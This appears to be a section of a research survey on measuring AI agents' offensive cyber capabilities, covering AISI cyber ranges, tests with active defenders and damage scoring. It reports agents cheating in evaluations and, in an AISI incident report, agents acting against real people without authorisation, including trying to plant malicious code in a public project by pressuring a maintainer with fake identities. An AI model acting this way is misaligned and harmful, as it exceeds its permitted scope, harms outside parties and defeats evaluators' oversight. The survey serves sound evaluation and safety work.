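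The models do differ in time and cost. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For defenders who need time to respond, the difference in time may matter more than a few extra steps.

The agents received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A fixed list of steps might not have revealed it, because an agent can complete a planted route by finding what the designers left for it.

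A tree drawn in advance would also have missed one route the agents took. AISI had intended them to break into the outer computers first, but an error in the router's settings let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. If the steps had been arranged in a line, the agents would have appeared to skip the opening ones and then succeed. Whichever structure a test begins with, an evaluator needs to reconstruct the route from the record of each run.

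Completed steps need the same check, in case the agent took a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Zero Energy's result also appears to conflict with Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. "Hardened" may mean different levels of protection in the two evaluations, and the router error made AISI's range easier than planned. Zero Energy also ran without some Windows protections, used software updates from before September 2026 and had no cloud services. The result is still a large advance on The Last Ones, which deliberately included a route through weak defences.

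### Defenders who respond

In these AISI tests, nobody tried to stop the attack as it happened. The Last Ones had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responding to incidents. The main idea of the 2011 kill chain is that a defender can break the chain, and a step count on such a range doesn't measure that.

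Sperisen and colleagues at RAND concluded in June 2026 that models might be close to solving nearly all capture-the-flag tasks, and might soon do the same on ranges with passive targets. They recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that these tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. The same agent might complete 20 steps against one team and only 5 against a better one.

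In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks with AI agents as both attackers and defenders. They instructed the attacking agent to follow the cyber kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, but scored it by the hidden strings it captured or the computers it controlled. The attacker's success ranged from 41 to 100 per cent across the scenarios without defenders, and fell to between 0 and 55 per cent with them.

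On two simulated networks, one with 6 computers and the other with 30, the best defence cut the share of strings captured from 100 per cent to zero. Those sessions lasted only an hour, so a defender who just delayed the attacker until time ran out would have got the same result. On a more complex company network with no such limit, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of compromised computers by 45 per cent, but did not stop it.

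A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster on that company network, but the attacker still took 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender. The defender had failed to change stolen passwords and had locked itself out. Hutchins and colleagues' table has separate columns for detecting an attack and denying it, and a test with defenders should also record the two separately, because faster detection didn't reduce the number of computers taken here.

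### Damage along the way

An agent can also complete a step while doing damage that the score ignores. This matters most when a company hires a penetration tester, who must find flaws without crashing the company's systems or looking through its customers' data. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project, Ho scored completed steps and damage separately. Four models each spent up to 30 minutes on a simulated business website and on a simulated water-treatment plant.

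Ho measured how many known flaws each agent reported, how often the system was working when a program checked it every 20 seconds, and how much risk the agent created by exposing personal data or making unsafe changes to the plant. Claude Haiku found 8 of the plant's 10 flaws, the best result for the plant, but the plant was working in only 17 per cent of checks. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the website's 11 flaws and kept the site running throughout, but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. Gemini Flash Lite exposed no personal records but found none of the website's flaws.

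An agent that does almost nothing will usually look safe, so the two scores must be read together. The risk score also has problems. Ho's formula is 1 / (1 + L), where L is the weighted total of risky events, so an agent with none should score 1. Agents with no recorded exposures or unsafe changes scored 0.69, which implies some further penalty that Ho does not explain. An unsafe change to the water plant lowered the score only to 0.61, while repeatedly viewing data pushed it close to zero. Ho ran each model once per scenario and rightly treats the results as a trial of the method.

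Agents can also cause damage outside the test. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs in which agents had internet access and the developers' filters against misuse were off. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

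AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The other nine runs were therefore by Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 attempts. That rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and an error in some instructions suggested that the task had no permitted solution. The agents were trying to solve the range, so they would have earned credit on a progress score if the actions had worked.

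Agents also found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind during the incident. Sperisen and colleagues similarly saw one AI model build on another's progress, which saved time and money. Unless the evaluator resets everything the agents can reach, a later run may receive credit for steps an earlier one completed.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing, with monitoring during each test and tighter limits on internet access.
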